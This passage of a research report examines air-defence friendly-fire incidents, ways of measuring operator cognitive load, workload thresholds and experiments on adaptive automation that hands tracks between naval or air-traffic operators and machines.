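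Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the crews' performance. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Long monitoring makes both hard to avoid. Hawley found that after 1991 the Army had assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and given them less training, on the common assumption that an automated system needs less skill. The training consisted largely of rote drills.

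The Army then added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

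The Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews check their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover all types of IFF failure.

### USS Vincennes

The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire. The ship's sensors had measured the aircraft correctly, but his crew gave him incorrect information about it.

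Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator also read a military IFF code. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the shared civil and military airport in Bandar Abbas and picked up another aircraft there.

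The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the track was a possible threat. The investigators attributed the misreadings largely to stress and to an expectation of attack, which led the crew to interpret the data to match it. The large screens did not show altitude, which made such errors easier to make. An operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

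The machine had the right data, but in an automatic mode the outcome would still have depended on the active doctrine statement. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft closing within a certain range could have destroyed the Airbus, while a rule that excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared it. A screen that showed "climbing" might also have prevented the shootdown with the captain still in charge.

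### Friendly fire since 2024

The most detailed recent findings are on the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that, according to the Navy's investigation, the ship's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

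The captain decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Published accounts of the heavily redacted report omit the Aegis mode and how long he had to decide. His role suggests that Aegis was in the approval tier or a more manual mode, but this is an inference.

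Much of the information he had was wrong or incomplete. The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch didn't know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Crew members believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land.

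When someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A veto was available, but nobody was sure enough to use it. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses human failures: too little joint training, cohesion, and "forceful backup", meaning subordinates who challenge a mistaken captain. The cruiser Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was protecting. Yet Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the system. Retraining only the Gettysburg's crew would not have fixed that fault on the other ships.

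Other cases add little about modes. In February 2024, for example, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone that its crew could not identify. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident* reports that both missed because of a technical error.

In the Iran war, three American F-15Es crashed over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Wall Street Journal sources said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot down all three, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that those sources were describing early findings, which Reuters could not verify. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports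 that US Congressional Research Service data list the losses as friendly fire. No public finding seems to give a system mode or a decision time. If a pilot did fire, the modes of a ground-based system may have played no part in the accident.

### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Who or what released the missile | Time to decide | Main false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain's decision | About 3 min 40 s | Crew's reports of descent and of a military code |
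| Tornado, 2003 | Crew; mode not stated | About 1 min | Missile classification, no IFF reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, after launchers went to ready | Not stated | False ballistic missile track |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain's decision; mode not public | Not public | Missile identification, faulty IFF |

A better tempo threshold would probably not have prevented the two accidents with known decision times. Both crews had more than the 25 seconds that the frigate's operator needs, so a trigger set there would have left the decision with them. A higher threshold would have passed the decision on the Tornado to a machine that had already misclassified it. Firing later would have been more useful, because it leaves more time to see whether a track behaves like an aircraft. However, a battery that waits until the last safe moment gives up a second shot if the first one misses.

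People and machines can both treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility. In an invented example, 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are near a ship. The missile never replies, and 1 percent of the aircraft fail to. One aircraft and one missile are then silent, so a silent track has a 50 percent chance of being the missile. If a fault on the ship raises the failure rate to 50 percent, 50 aircraft and one missile are silent, and the chance falls to about 2 percent, even though a silent track looks the same on the operator's screen.

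Requiring a person's approval doesn't solve this, because that person relies on the same faulty reading. A second source of information, such as a voice call to the aircraft or a working data link, would help more. The switching rule should also depend on whether the IFF system is working. If it fails, the ship should lose permission to fire automatically at anything that could be an aircraft, unless another sensor can tell whether it is one.

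Training crews to trust the machine less would have helped with the Tornado and perhaps on the Gettysburg, where investigators criticised over-reliance on the ship's technology, but the Vincennes crew needed to trust the altitude readout more. All three crews needed to know which readings were reliable at that moment, and the equipment often didn't show this. Crews also needed to know which tier was active, which was often just as unclear. A display showing that the next available launcher would fire by itself might have prevented the order that destroyed the F/A-18.

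These cases can't be used to estimate how often such systems make mistakes, because they entered the record when something went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, discusses Iran Air 655, two later airliner shootdowns and the Patriot incidents, but comparable detail about crews correctly holding fire is hard to find. Near misses often go uncounted too. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991, and the Hessen's mistake would have looked far worse if its missiles had worked.

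In the 2003 war, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent, even if the engagements were independent. Pilots would need a different figure, the chance of being shot down on a flight past a battery. To calculate it, the Army would need to know how many friendly aircraft its batteries tracked and did not fire on. To compare the modes, it would also need to know which mode each battery was in at the time.

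## Cognitive load: how it is estimated and where a limit can be set

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was reportedly monitoring up to 50 tracks, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the battery could detect whether this was more than the crew could handle. A trigger based on cognitive load needs both a way to measure that load and a limit, and the limits in common use are supported by rather little evidence.

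Cognitive load is hard to estimate partly because researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. Cain's *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* found no accepted definition after 40 years of interest in the topic. People use "workload" for the demands of a task, the effort someone puts into meeting them, and the resulting performance. These don't always rise together. Sixteen tracks may demand more than the frigate's operator can do, while her effort stays moderate because she has given up on half of them.

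### Four kinds of measure

Self-ratings record how loaded a person feels. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments to build one of the best-known scales, which has six parts, including mental demand, effort and frustration. The main alternative, SWAT (the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique), has three: time load, mental effort and psychological stress. People usually fill in such scales after a task, so the ratings come minutes late and depend on memory. A single question with five possible answers is quicker, and Dutch experimenters have asked operators one every 80 to 100 seconds, but answering it adds to a busy person's work. According to Cain, ratings also tend to reflect the load on working memory better than the load from well-practised actions, so an officer who identifies airliners by routine may feel no busier when their number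 doubles.

Performance measures track how well the work is done. Laboratory researchers often add a second, artificial task and measure how badly people do it, which is hardly possible in a warship's command centre. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore use the operator's real job. They time her responses and count the tracks on which her picture differs from the machine's. A growing count suggests that she is falling behind, but it can also grow because the machine is wrong. If a Patriot operator had correctly judged the Tornado to be a friendly aircraft, such a system would have counted the disagreement as a sign that he was overloaded.

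A better sign may be the number of tracks the operator hasn't looked at yet, which the Dutch system labels "pending". Many pending tracks mean she lacks time, whereas many "unknown" tracks mean she has looked but lacks data. The machine probably lacks the same data, so handing it the unknown tracks would help little. Both counts still lag behind workload, as response times do. According to a National Academies report on soldiers' workload, measuring output would largely be enough if nobody needed to predict overload.

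Physiological measures estimate load from the body's response. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite laboratory systems that estimated load with better than 90 percent accuracy by combining several signals. Those systems needed eye trackers and body-worn sensors, which Conklin et al. consider too invasive or too fragile for a submarine's watch floor.

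Eye trackers don't touch the operator. In *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation* (2009), de Greef, Lafeber and colleagues tested them on students at a simulated naval workstation and got usable data from 13. The students' gaze rested on a track for an average of 249 milliseconds at low load, 288 at normal load and 335 at high load. Their pupils widened between low and normal load but not measurably between normal and high load, the difference an overload trigger has to detect. Pupils also react to the brightness of the screen and the room. The length and speed of the eyes' jumps from one point to the next showed no effect of load.

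Even gaze duration would make a poor trigger if everyone had the same threshold, because people differ so much. Assuming bell curves, the published averages and spreads imply that a threshold halfway between the averages for normal and high load would catch about 57 percent of the students at high load and wrongly flag about 41 percent of them at normal load. Comparing each person with their own normal reading should work much better. But the experiment compared averages over whole scenarios, so it doesn't show how many seconds or minutes of gaze data a system would need to detect overload.

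Models of task demand estimate workload without data from the operator. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, in *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, describe a method that the Douglas Aircraft Company first applied in 1975. Analysts list everything a pilot must do in a phase of flight, down to moving a hand to a switch, add up the seconds each task takes, and divide the total by the time available. Because the method adds up tasks as if the pilot did them one at a time, it overstates the load when the pilot can do two at once, such as listening while setting a switch.

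Conklin and colleagues propose a much coarser model for submarines, using data that the vessel already records. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, count as high load. So does a torpedo in the water or a person overboard, whatever else is happening. They call these candidate rules that still need calibration. Their central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, is untested.

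Demand models can predict workload in advance, but their predictions can differ from the person's actual load. Cain notes that some early models could not postpone or hand over tasks, as busy people do, and so predicted unrealistic peaks. Decoys can also mislead demand models. Conklin and colleagues leave the rate at which displays change out of their estimate, partly because an adversary might influence it.

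### Neerincx's three factors

De Greef and Arciszewski took their model of task demand from Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, who developed it for people controlling ships and industrial processes. It has three factors:

- Time occupied is the share of the available time that the operator's tasks take up.
- The level of information processing describes how much thought the tasks need. Some actions are automatic, some follow a known procedure, and some require the operator to work out a new problem, which puts a heavy load on working memory.
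- Task-set switches are changes from one task to another with a different goal, different knowledge and different objects. Each one costs time and effort.

The factors affect one another, since hard thinking and frequent switching both take time. Neerincx treats them as the three dimensions of a cube and marks four regions where problems are likely. If all three are high, the operator is overloaded. An operator who is busy and often has to switch tasks risks "cognitive lock-up", which means sticking with one task although another has become more urgent. Constant work that is simple and uniform leads to lapses of vigilance. If all three factors are low for long enough, the operator is underloaded.

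This is why a simple count of tracks can be misleading. The frigate's operator handles a dozen airliners with little thought and little switching between tasks. Four fast tracks raise the count by only a third, but she must now identify each one, warn the captain, prepare an engagement, and return to the airliners in between.

De Greef and Arciszewski express the model in quantities that a ship's computer can count. They use the total number of tracks to represent time occupied. They expect a switch from identifying to engaging to add more load than a switch between tracks within the same task. They use the tracks' identities to represent complexity. In 2007 they rated handling hostile tracks as rule-following, and so easier than handling unknown or suspect ones. Two years later they put hostile tracks among the hardest, because a track labelled hostile may not be about to attack, and somebody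 has to judge its intent. Because they didn't estimate how much load each kind of track or switch adds, their version can show that one situation imposes more load than another, but not the load at which an operator will fail.

Neerincx reports that performance in a realistic simulator of a Dutch frigate's control centre fell substantially in the problem regions. He adds that researchers must determine the exact boundaries of these regions separately for each kind of work.

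### Where the 70 to 80 percent rule comes from

The best-known boundary is the rule that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. Suppose the frigate's operator needs 15 seconds on average to decide about a track and another 10 to check on it later, 25 seconds in all. At 70 percent she works 42 seconds of every minute, which is enough for about 1.7 tracks. At 80 percent she works 48 seconds, enough for about 1.9. (These 25 seconds are an average, unlike the 25 seconds used for missile deadlines.)

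The result depends heavily on what work the designers count. If they left out the 10 seconds of later checking, they would set the limit at 2.8 to 3.2 tracks a minute, and the operator would have 70 to 80 seconds of work every minute.

Neerincx attributes the rule to a 1992 work by Beevis on techniques for analysing human-machine systems, and calls it only a notion that such assessments often rest on. Lee, Kolling and Lewis cite better evidence in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. In simulations of air traffic control, Schmidt found in 1978 that delays rose rapidly once controllers were busy 65 to 75 percent of the time. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A 2010 experiment by Cummings and others, in which operators controlled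 several drones with planning software, suggested the same figure.

That is reasonable support for a danger zone somewhere around 70 percent in work made up of many short tasks, but weaker support for a sharp limit. When Lee and colleagues had 28 students keep simulated aircraft apart, errors rose in a straight line with time occupied, with no visible jump at 70 percent. Their fitted line puts the error rate at 33.0 percent of decisions when time occupied is 70 percent, and 34.4 percent when it is 80 percent. But they calculated time occupied from the start of each break, so the students with the highest values had also worked longest without a rest, and the two effects can't be separated.

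A figure near 70 percent can also mean something quite different. A National Academies report describes an American air traffic model in which a controller needed a second person once the modelled tasks filled 600 of 900 seconds, or 67 percent. The modellers assumed that tasks outside the model filled the remaining third. They set the threshold by consulting the managers of control facilities, and they no longer use it.

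Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why delays climb so fast without any special point at 70 percent. If tracks arrive at random and each takes exactly 25 seconds, the average wait before the operator starts on a track is

average wait = 25 s × time occupied ÷ (2 × (1 − time occupied))

| Time occupied | Tracks a minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 13 s |
| 70% | 1.7 | 29 s |
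| 80% | 1.9 | 50 s |
| 90% | 2.2 | 113 s |

The wait grows faster and faster as the spare time shrinks, so the right limit depends on how long a track can safely wait. If the average wait may not exceed 15 seconds, the formula gives a limit of about 55 percent. If a minute is acceptable, as it might be for distant airliners, the limit is about 83 percent. In practice, an operator who can tell which tracks are most dangerous before examining them would take those first, which shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for the rest.

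Designers must also choose the period over which to average. Lee and colleagues note that being busy 70 percent of the time over 20 minutes can mean 14 minutes of continuous work and then a six-minute break, or seven minutes of work and three of rest, twice. If a missile arrives in the thirteenth minute, the operator is fully occupied, even though the 20-minute average looks acceptable. In their experiment, the effects of being busy didn't carry over from one stretch of work to the next, even though the breaks lasted only 8 to 30 seconds. That favours a short averaging period for the upper limit, though sessions of under 20 minutes can't show what happens late in a long watch.

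### Redline scores

Some researchers have looked for a "redline" on rating scales, a score above which performance is likely to suffer. The best-known is for SWAT, proposed at 40 ± 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It came from a review of completed studies, most of which used batteries of laboratory tasks. Researchers later tested it with an air-to-ground combat task, judging performance by an objective criterion, and found a redline in the same range.

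Two lines of evidence agree on this limit, which is more support than most workload limits have. The range is wide, though, and starts low. SWAT has three dimensions with three levels each. If all dimensions and steps counted equally, an operator who chose the middle level on each would score 50, the top of the range. A trigger at 30 would fire for many people who feel moderately busy, while a trigger at 50 might miss some who are already making mistakes.

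NASA-TLX seems to have no equally well-supported redline. Other methods have limits that somebody simply picked. One widely used model scores the visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demands of each task. Cain calls its overload limit "rather arbitrary", but adds that the model has helped designers find where a system might overburden its users. Stone and colleagues avoided the problem by using their figures only to compare one cockpit with another, because no universally accepted scale of workload existed. Such a comparison is enough for choosing between two designs, but an automatic trigger needs an absolute value.

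### Two naval experiments

De Greef and Arciszewski tested their approach in two experiments, published together in 2009. The first used 18 students, who also supplied the eye measurements described above. Each student sat at a simplified ship's workstation and had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles, and destroy any track that dived towards the ship.

| Scenario | Tracks | Tracks behaving as hostile |
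|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
| Normal | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

The students rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds. The ratings rose sharply from each scenario to the next, by far more than chance would explain. De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that the number of tracks and the number behaving unusually are both good indicators of load. The data support the two together but not each one separately, because both rose at once. The busiest scenario had almost four times as many tracks as the quietest and 16 times as many hostile ones, and either change alone might have produced most of the effect. Four scenarios, with 20 or 40 tracks and two or ten of them hostile, would have separated the two. A trigger needs to separate them because it is much safer to hand the machine the tracks of twenty airliners than those of ten possible attackers.

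The second experiment used professionals, four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. They worked at a realistic workstation through scenarios of about 20 minutes. Some involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. De Greef and Arciszewski mainly wanted to compare a system that took over work with one that didn't, but they also used the runs without such help to look for signs of workload.

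The crews fell behind in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks. They left more tracks waiting for a first look, responded more slowly to the system's signals, and left more signals unanswered. Yet the ratings they gave every 80 seconds were no higher than in the warfare scenarios, even though the analysis counted a missing rating as a five, the highest level.

De Greef and Arciszewski's explanation is that the crews concentrated on the more important tracks in a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of leaving the others unidentified, which kept their effort at a comfortable level. That is a sensible way to get through an eight-hour watch. One participant said afterwards that his rating should have been five for much of the time, since he "did not get all the work done".

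The finding deserves some caution because only eight people took part, and the statistical tests seem to treat many readings from the same person as largely independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. De Greef and Arciszewski also formed their hypotheses after a first look at the same data. All the scenarios were meant to be demanding, so the ratings may have had little room to differ. The narrowing of attention is an interpretation, supported by the participant's remark and by Veltman and Jansen's earlier finding that people facing higher demands either try harder or lower their goals.

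Even so, the result is a serious problem for any trigger that relies on self-rating. Suppose the frigate's operator copes with a crowded screen by watching only the tracks within 20 miles. She honestly reports a three, so the trigger doesn't fire. The four fast tracks then appear at the edge of radar range, where she has stopped watching. A rule that lets the operator ask for help has the same weakness, because she asks only if she feels overloaded. The students' ratings did rise with load, but their load varied widely. Ratings may therefore detect the difference between 9 tracks and 34 but miss smaller differences that matter.

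De Greef and Arciszewski recommend including some performance measures, and a count of pending tracks would probably have exposed the problem in their second experiment. However, performance measures have to fit the job. The warfare officers left more signals unanswered than the assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. They had been trained to handle the dangerous cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, but they had no assistant in the experiment. A threshold based on the assistants' results would be triggered by officers who were following their Navy training.

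### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it fires, because overload is rare in a normal watch. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 5 percent of minutes, and the detector detects 90 percent of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 minutes, the operator is overloaded for 50, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also gives 95 false alarms in the other 950 minutes. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, about a third, are correct.

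| Share of minutes with overload | Correct alarms in 1,000 minutes | False alarms in 1,000 minutes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row resembles many laboratory tests, in which participants spend a third or half of their time under high load. The same detector that looks excellent in those tests would produce about 11 correct and 23 false alarms in a four-hour watch. If each alarm moved tracks to the machine, it would take work from the operator 23 times when the operator didn't need help. Pilots have switched off ground-collision warnings that were less of a nuisance than this.

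Lowering the false-alarm rate helps most. To make half the alarms correct without missing more overload, the designers would have to cut it from 10 percent to under 5 percent. Another option is to wait until the detector has fired in two successive minutes. If its errors were independent and overload lasted through both minutes, about 81 percent of alarms would be correct. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. An operator whose pulse is fast because she has just climbed three flights of stairs could trigger false alarms in both minutes. Waiting also delays the alarm by a minute, which is longer than the 55 seconds she has for a missile at 300 m/s.

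The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. A detector that is right a third of the time may be good enough for drawing the operator's attention to a neglected track, since an unnecessary prompt does little harm, but it's not good enough for passing the identification of a possible airliner to the machine.

### More targets and alerts than people can check

AI systems can relieve people of searching but leave them with more results than they can check. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief about the war in Ukraine, the Ukrainian system Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video. It doesn't fire, and people still validate the targets. If a proper check took 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, 12,000 checks would take 4,000 hours. That would fill the 40-hour weeks of 100 people, or of about 143 if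 each were occupied only 70 percent of the time. Many of these assets will never become targets, so fewer people would be needed, but the piece gives no figures for review times or approval rates.

Computer security shows what happens when the flow of alerts isn't reduced. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and said that 83 percent were false. Studies have found that 85 to 99.4 percent of hospital alarms were invalid. People in both settings learn to ignore whole classes of alerts, which is reasonable when most are false but can cause them to miss a real one. Conklin and colleagues expect the same of a submariner monitoring a network of nearly a thousand devices, where a rootkit (hidden software that gives an intruder control) appears in the same list as an outdated printer.

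Measuring how long a reviewer is busy can miss such overload. Suppose a reviewer receives three proposals a minute and needs 25 seconds to check each one, so she has 75 seconds of work every minute. If she starts approving them after 5 seconds each, she is busy for 15 seconds a minute, and the system records a load of only 25 percent. A load model should therefore use the time a proper check takes, measured beforehand in tests, rather than the time the reviewer spends.

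The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given period, and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. But a careful reviewer would also approve 98 percent of a machine's proposals if 98 percent of them were right. A better test would be to mix in some proposals known to be wrong and see whether the reviewer rejects them, with the system blocking any action on them.

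A limit on alerts also leaves open how the remaining alerts are handled. Conklin and colleagues would let the AI handle low-value alerts alone when the crew is busy and show the operator only the riskiest step in the most serious cases. When communications allow, the AI could send difficult cases to experts on shore. They estimate the chance of an intrusion separately from the crew's load, so that even a busy crew would see more alerts when the vessel is connected to outside networks. They acknowledge that the design might teach operators to accept whatever the AI decides, so the system would log every alert it handled alone and regularly require people to review some of them.

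This arrangement is plausible for printer warnings, but strikes on targets that nobody has checked should normally wait, because the force usually sets the pace of its strikes.

### Too little to do

Cognitive load also needs a lower limit, but no figure for it seems to be as widely used as the 70 to 80 percent rule. In the students' experiment, "underload" was only the name of the scenario with nine tracks. The students rated their load lower in that scenario, but this doesn't show that they performed worse.

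Duration matters more for underload than for overload. Neerincx notes that a person can be overloaded at any moment, whereas underload takes time to appear and causes no problem in periods under five minutes. When people have to watch a process continuously without acting, their performance can decline after as little as ten minutes. The overload trigger should therefore react within about a minute, while the underload trigger can average load over ten or twenty minutes without much harm.

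Time occupied is a poor basis for the lower trigger, because an operator who stares at a screen waiting for something to happen is occupied all the time. In Neerincx's model, only the complexity and the switching are low for her. Her self-rating may not help either, since Cain observes that monitoring can count as low workload even though sustaining attention on it is hard. The time since her last decision would probably be a better signal. After ten minutes without one, the machine could return a few airliners for her to identify, which is useful work and gives her a reason to look at the whole screen.

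## What happens to operators when control passes to automation and back

Automation that takes over tracks when an operator is busy and returns them when she is idle helps her only if the relief outweighs the disruption of each transfer. Experiments generally find that the relief improves performance. The evidence that the timing of transfers matters is weaker, and few experiments seem to have tested how well operators in military tasks take the work back.

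### Trials of automation that starts when load rises

To show that the timing of automation helps, researchers need a yoked control group or a group that gets the same amount of automation at random times. A comparison with a group that has the automation throughout tests only whether switching is better than leaving it on.

In Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment, people supervised simulated uninhabited aircraft while a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) estimated from their bodily signals when their workload was high. Help at those moments improved performance compared with no help, and improved it significantly more than help at random moments did. Help worked better still when Wilson and Russell set the difficulty level that triggered it separately for each person instead of using a group average, which makes sense given how much people's readings differ.

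In *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, Prinzel (1998) had 36 participants do a tracking task, continually correcting the drift of a moving marker, while they listened for an unusual tone. In one group, the system switched the tracking between manual and automatic according to each person's brain activity. A second, yoked group got the same sequences of switches as the first, and a third group got random ones. The first group made smaller tracking errors than either of the others and rated their workload lower. Since the yoked group had just as much automation, this is good evidence that the timing of the switches made the difference.

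Taking back control is unusually easy in the tracking task, though, because a participant can see at a glance where the marker is and needs to know nothing about the last five minutes. The frigate's operator needs to know whether a track has been climbing, whether it answered radio calls, and why the automation classified it as neutral.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers had an aid that worked out descent paths. The aid was always on, on only in heavy traffic, or on only in light traffic. Pupil and heart-rate measurements showed the clearest benefit when it was on only in heavy traffic. The advantage over the always-on aid is a little surprising, because that aid was also available in heavy traffic. Perhaps an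 aid takes some attention even when nobody needs it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also report their own experiment, in which each participant supervised a simulated uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle. Participants had to identify targets in the aircraft's video, reroute the ground vehicle around obstacles, answer messages, and notice when icons changed on a map. If a participant noticed fewer than half of the map changes, software took over identifying targets. The comparison conditions were manual work throughout and "static" automation, in which the same software came on at a fixed point in the mission for everybody.

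Before the software came on, the conditions did not differ significantly. Afterwards, people noticed more map changes with either form of automation than without, and most when their own performance had triggered the software. Answers to questions about how threatening the enemy units were showed a similar pattern. Rated workload was lower with either form of automation than with manual work.

This experiment had no random condition, but the static condition, in which the software came on at a fixed point, is a fairly demanding control. Everyone in that condition got the software, while people in the adaptive condition who kept noticing the changes did not, so the adaptive condition produced better results with presumably no more automation. The map task supplied both the trigger and the main measure of success, which is a weakness, although the questions about threat lend independent support.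 Parasuraman and colleagues themselves doubt that such a trigger would work on real missions. Performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to react, and a map test would give soldiers another task.

The Dutch naval trial used more experienced people and a more realistic task, but its comparison was weaker. The four warfare officers and four assistants worked through scenarios with and without an adaptive mode, in which the system took over tracks. The triggers relied mainly on the operators' performance and less on the number and kind of tracks. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports that efficiency rose by 60 percent overall and by 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, apparently the ones with smugglers and possible terrorists.

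The trial seems not to have tested automation that ran at random times or all the time, so the 60 percent gain in efficiency includes both the benefit of the machine's work and any benefit of its timing. A machine that identified the same number of tracks at arbitrary moments might have produced much of that gain. A crew can also get through its tracks faster while mislabelling more of them, so higher efficiency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

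De Greef and Arciszewski report that operators' workload ratings and trust did not differ between the two modes. The workload result is unsurprising, because the crews seem to have kept their effort at a comfortable level by ignoring distant tracks when they were busy. When the machine handled some of the tracks, they could look further out and feel as busy as before.

The trial also found no negative side effects, but a trial of eight people is weak evidence that there are none. If a side effect affected one operator in ten, there would be a 43 percent chance that nobody in a group of eight had it. Scenarios of about 20 minutes can't show whether operators lose skill after a year of letting the machine identify most tracks.

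### How a lower threshold affects operators

Few researchers have varied the threshold. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, did so with 18 students and staff from an aerospace faculty, who guided simulated aircraft through a sector by changing the aircraft's headings. The researchers defined a conflict as two aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes, and a bad decision as one that increased the number of conflicts.

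This trigger is meant to prevent overload rather than react to it. Controllers under pressure often create more work for themselves later. In one cited study of operational data, controllers' responses to half of the short-term conflict alerts set off further alerts.

In three conditions, support began after one, two or three bad decisions. For the next 30 seconds, the system proposed solutions to conflicts and carried out each one after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it, so it ran at the veto tier. Participants in the fourth condition worked without this support, but all participants had the usual conflict warnings.

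| Support begins after | Median number of short-term conflict alerts | Median acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| One bad decision | 0 | 7.5 |
| Two bad decisions | 2 | 7 |
| Three bad decisions | 2 | 8 |
| No support | 2 | Not applicable |

Participants had significantly fewer alerts when support began after a single bad decision, the lowest threshold, than in any other condition. They also gave fewer heading changes than when working alone, but their total number of actions stayed about the same because accepting and rejecting proposals replaced some of the work of steering aircraft.

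Participants' workload did not fall measurably. Ratings taken every minute were slightly lower with more support, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the NASA-TLX scale, which participants filled in after each run, total workload showed no clear pattern, while frustration made up more of it when support came early. Participants explained that the machine's proposals interfered with their own plans. Some had thought two or three moves ahead, and the machine's solution to the current conflict spoiled their next move, even though it was sometimes better than their own. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that the frustration cancelled out the relief and that acceptance fell, but the acceptance scores in the table differ by no more than chance would explain.

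The experiment can't separate the effect of better timing from that of more automation, because a lower threshold produces both. It had no condition in which people got proposals at random times or throughout, and a run with full automation had no participants. The participants weren't professional controllers, who would probably have longer plans to disrupt.

A similar conflict could easily arise on the frigate. Suppose the operator leaves an airliner unidentified for a minute because she expects it to turn at the next point on its route, which would confirm what it is. A system with a low threshold classifies the delay as neglect and takes over the track. It may well identify the airliner correctly, but she has to stop and find out why the label changed. She may also stop to check the next track, because she no longer knows which ones the system will leave to her. A display that let her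 mark a track as "waiting for the turn" would avoid this, provided the mark expired before the track reached a critical range.

*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that designers have little guidance. Many researchers have compared types of trigger, but few explain how they chose a threshold. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which a tracking task switched back and forth at fixed intervals. More frequent switching improved performance but raised workload ratings, which again suggests that a low threshold improves performance while increasing the operator's workload.

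IJtsma and colleagues conclude that machines should not intervene in decisions unless they can infer what the person intends. They suggest that machines gather information for the controller and leave the whole decision to her. On the frigate, the system might automatically show that a track is climbing along a civil air route, without labelling it neutral. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues limit the risk by having their digital assistant for air traffic controllers take over only non-critical support tasks and follow explicit rules for changing mode.

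The advice to stay out of decisions can't apply to the missile at 900 m/s, because the operator has no time to decide. It applies best to the airliners, where she has a plan and enough time to carry it out.

### Losing track while the machine works

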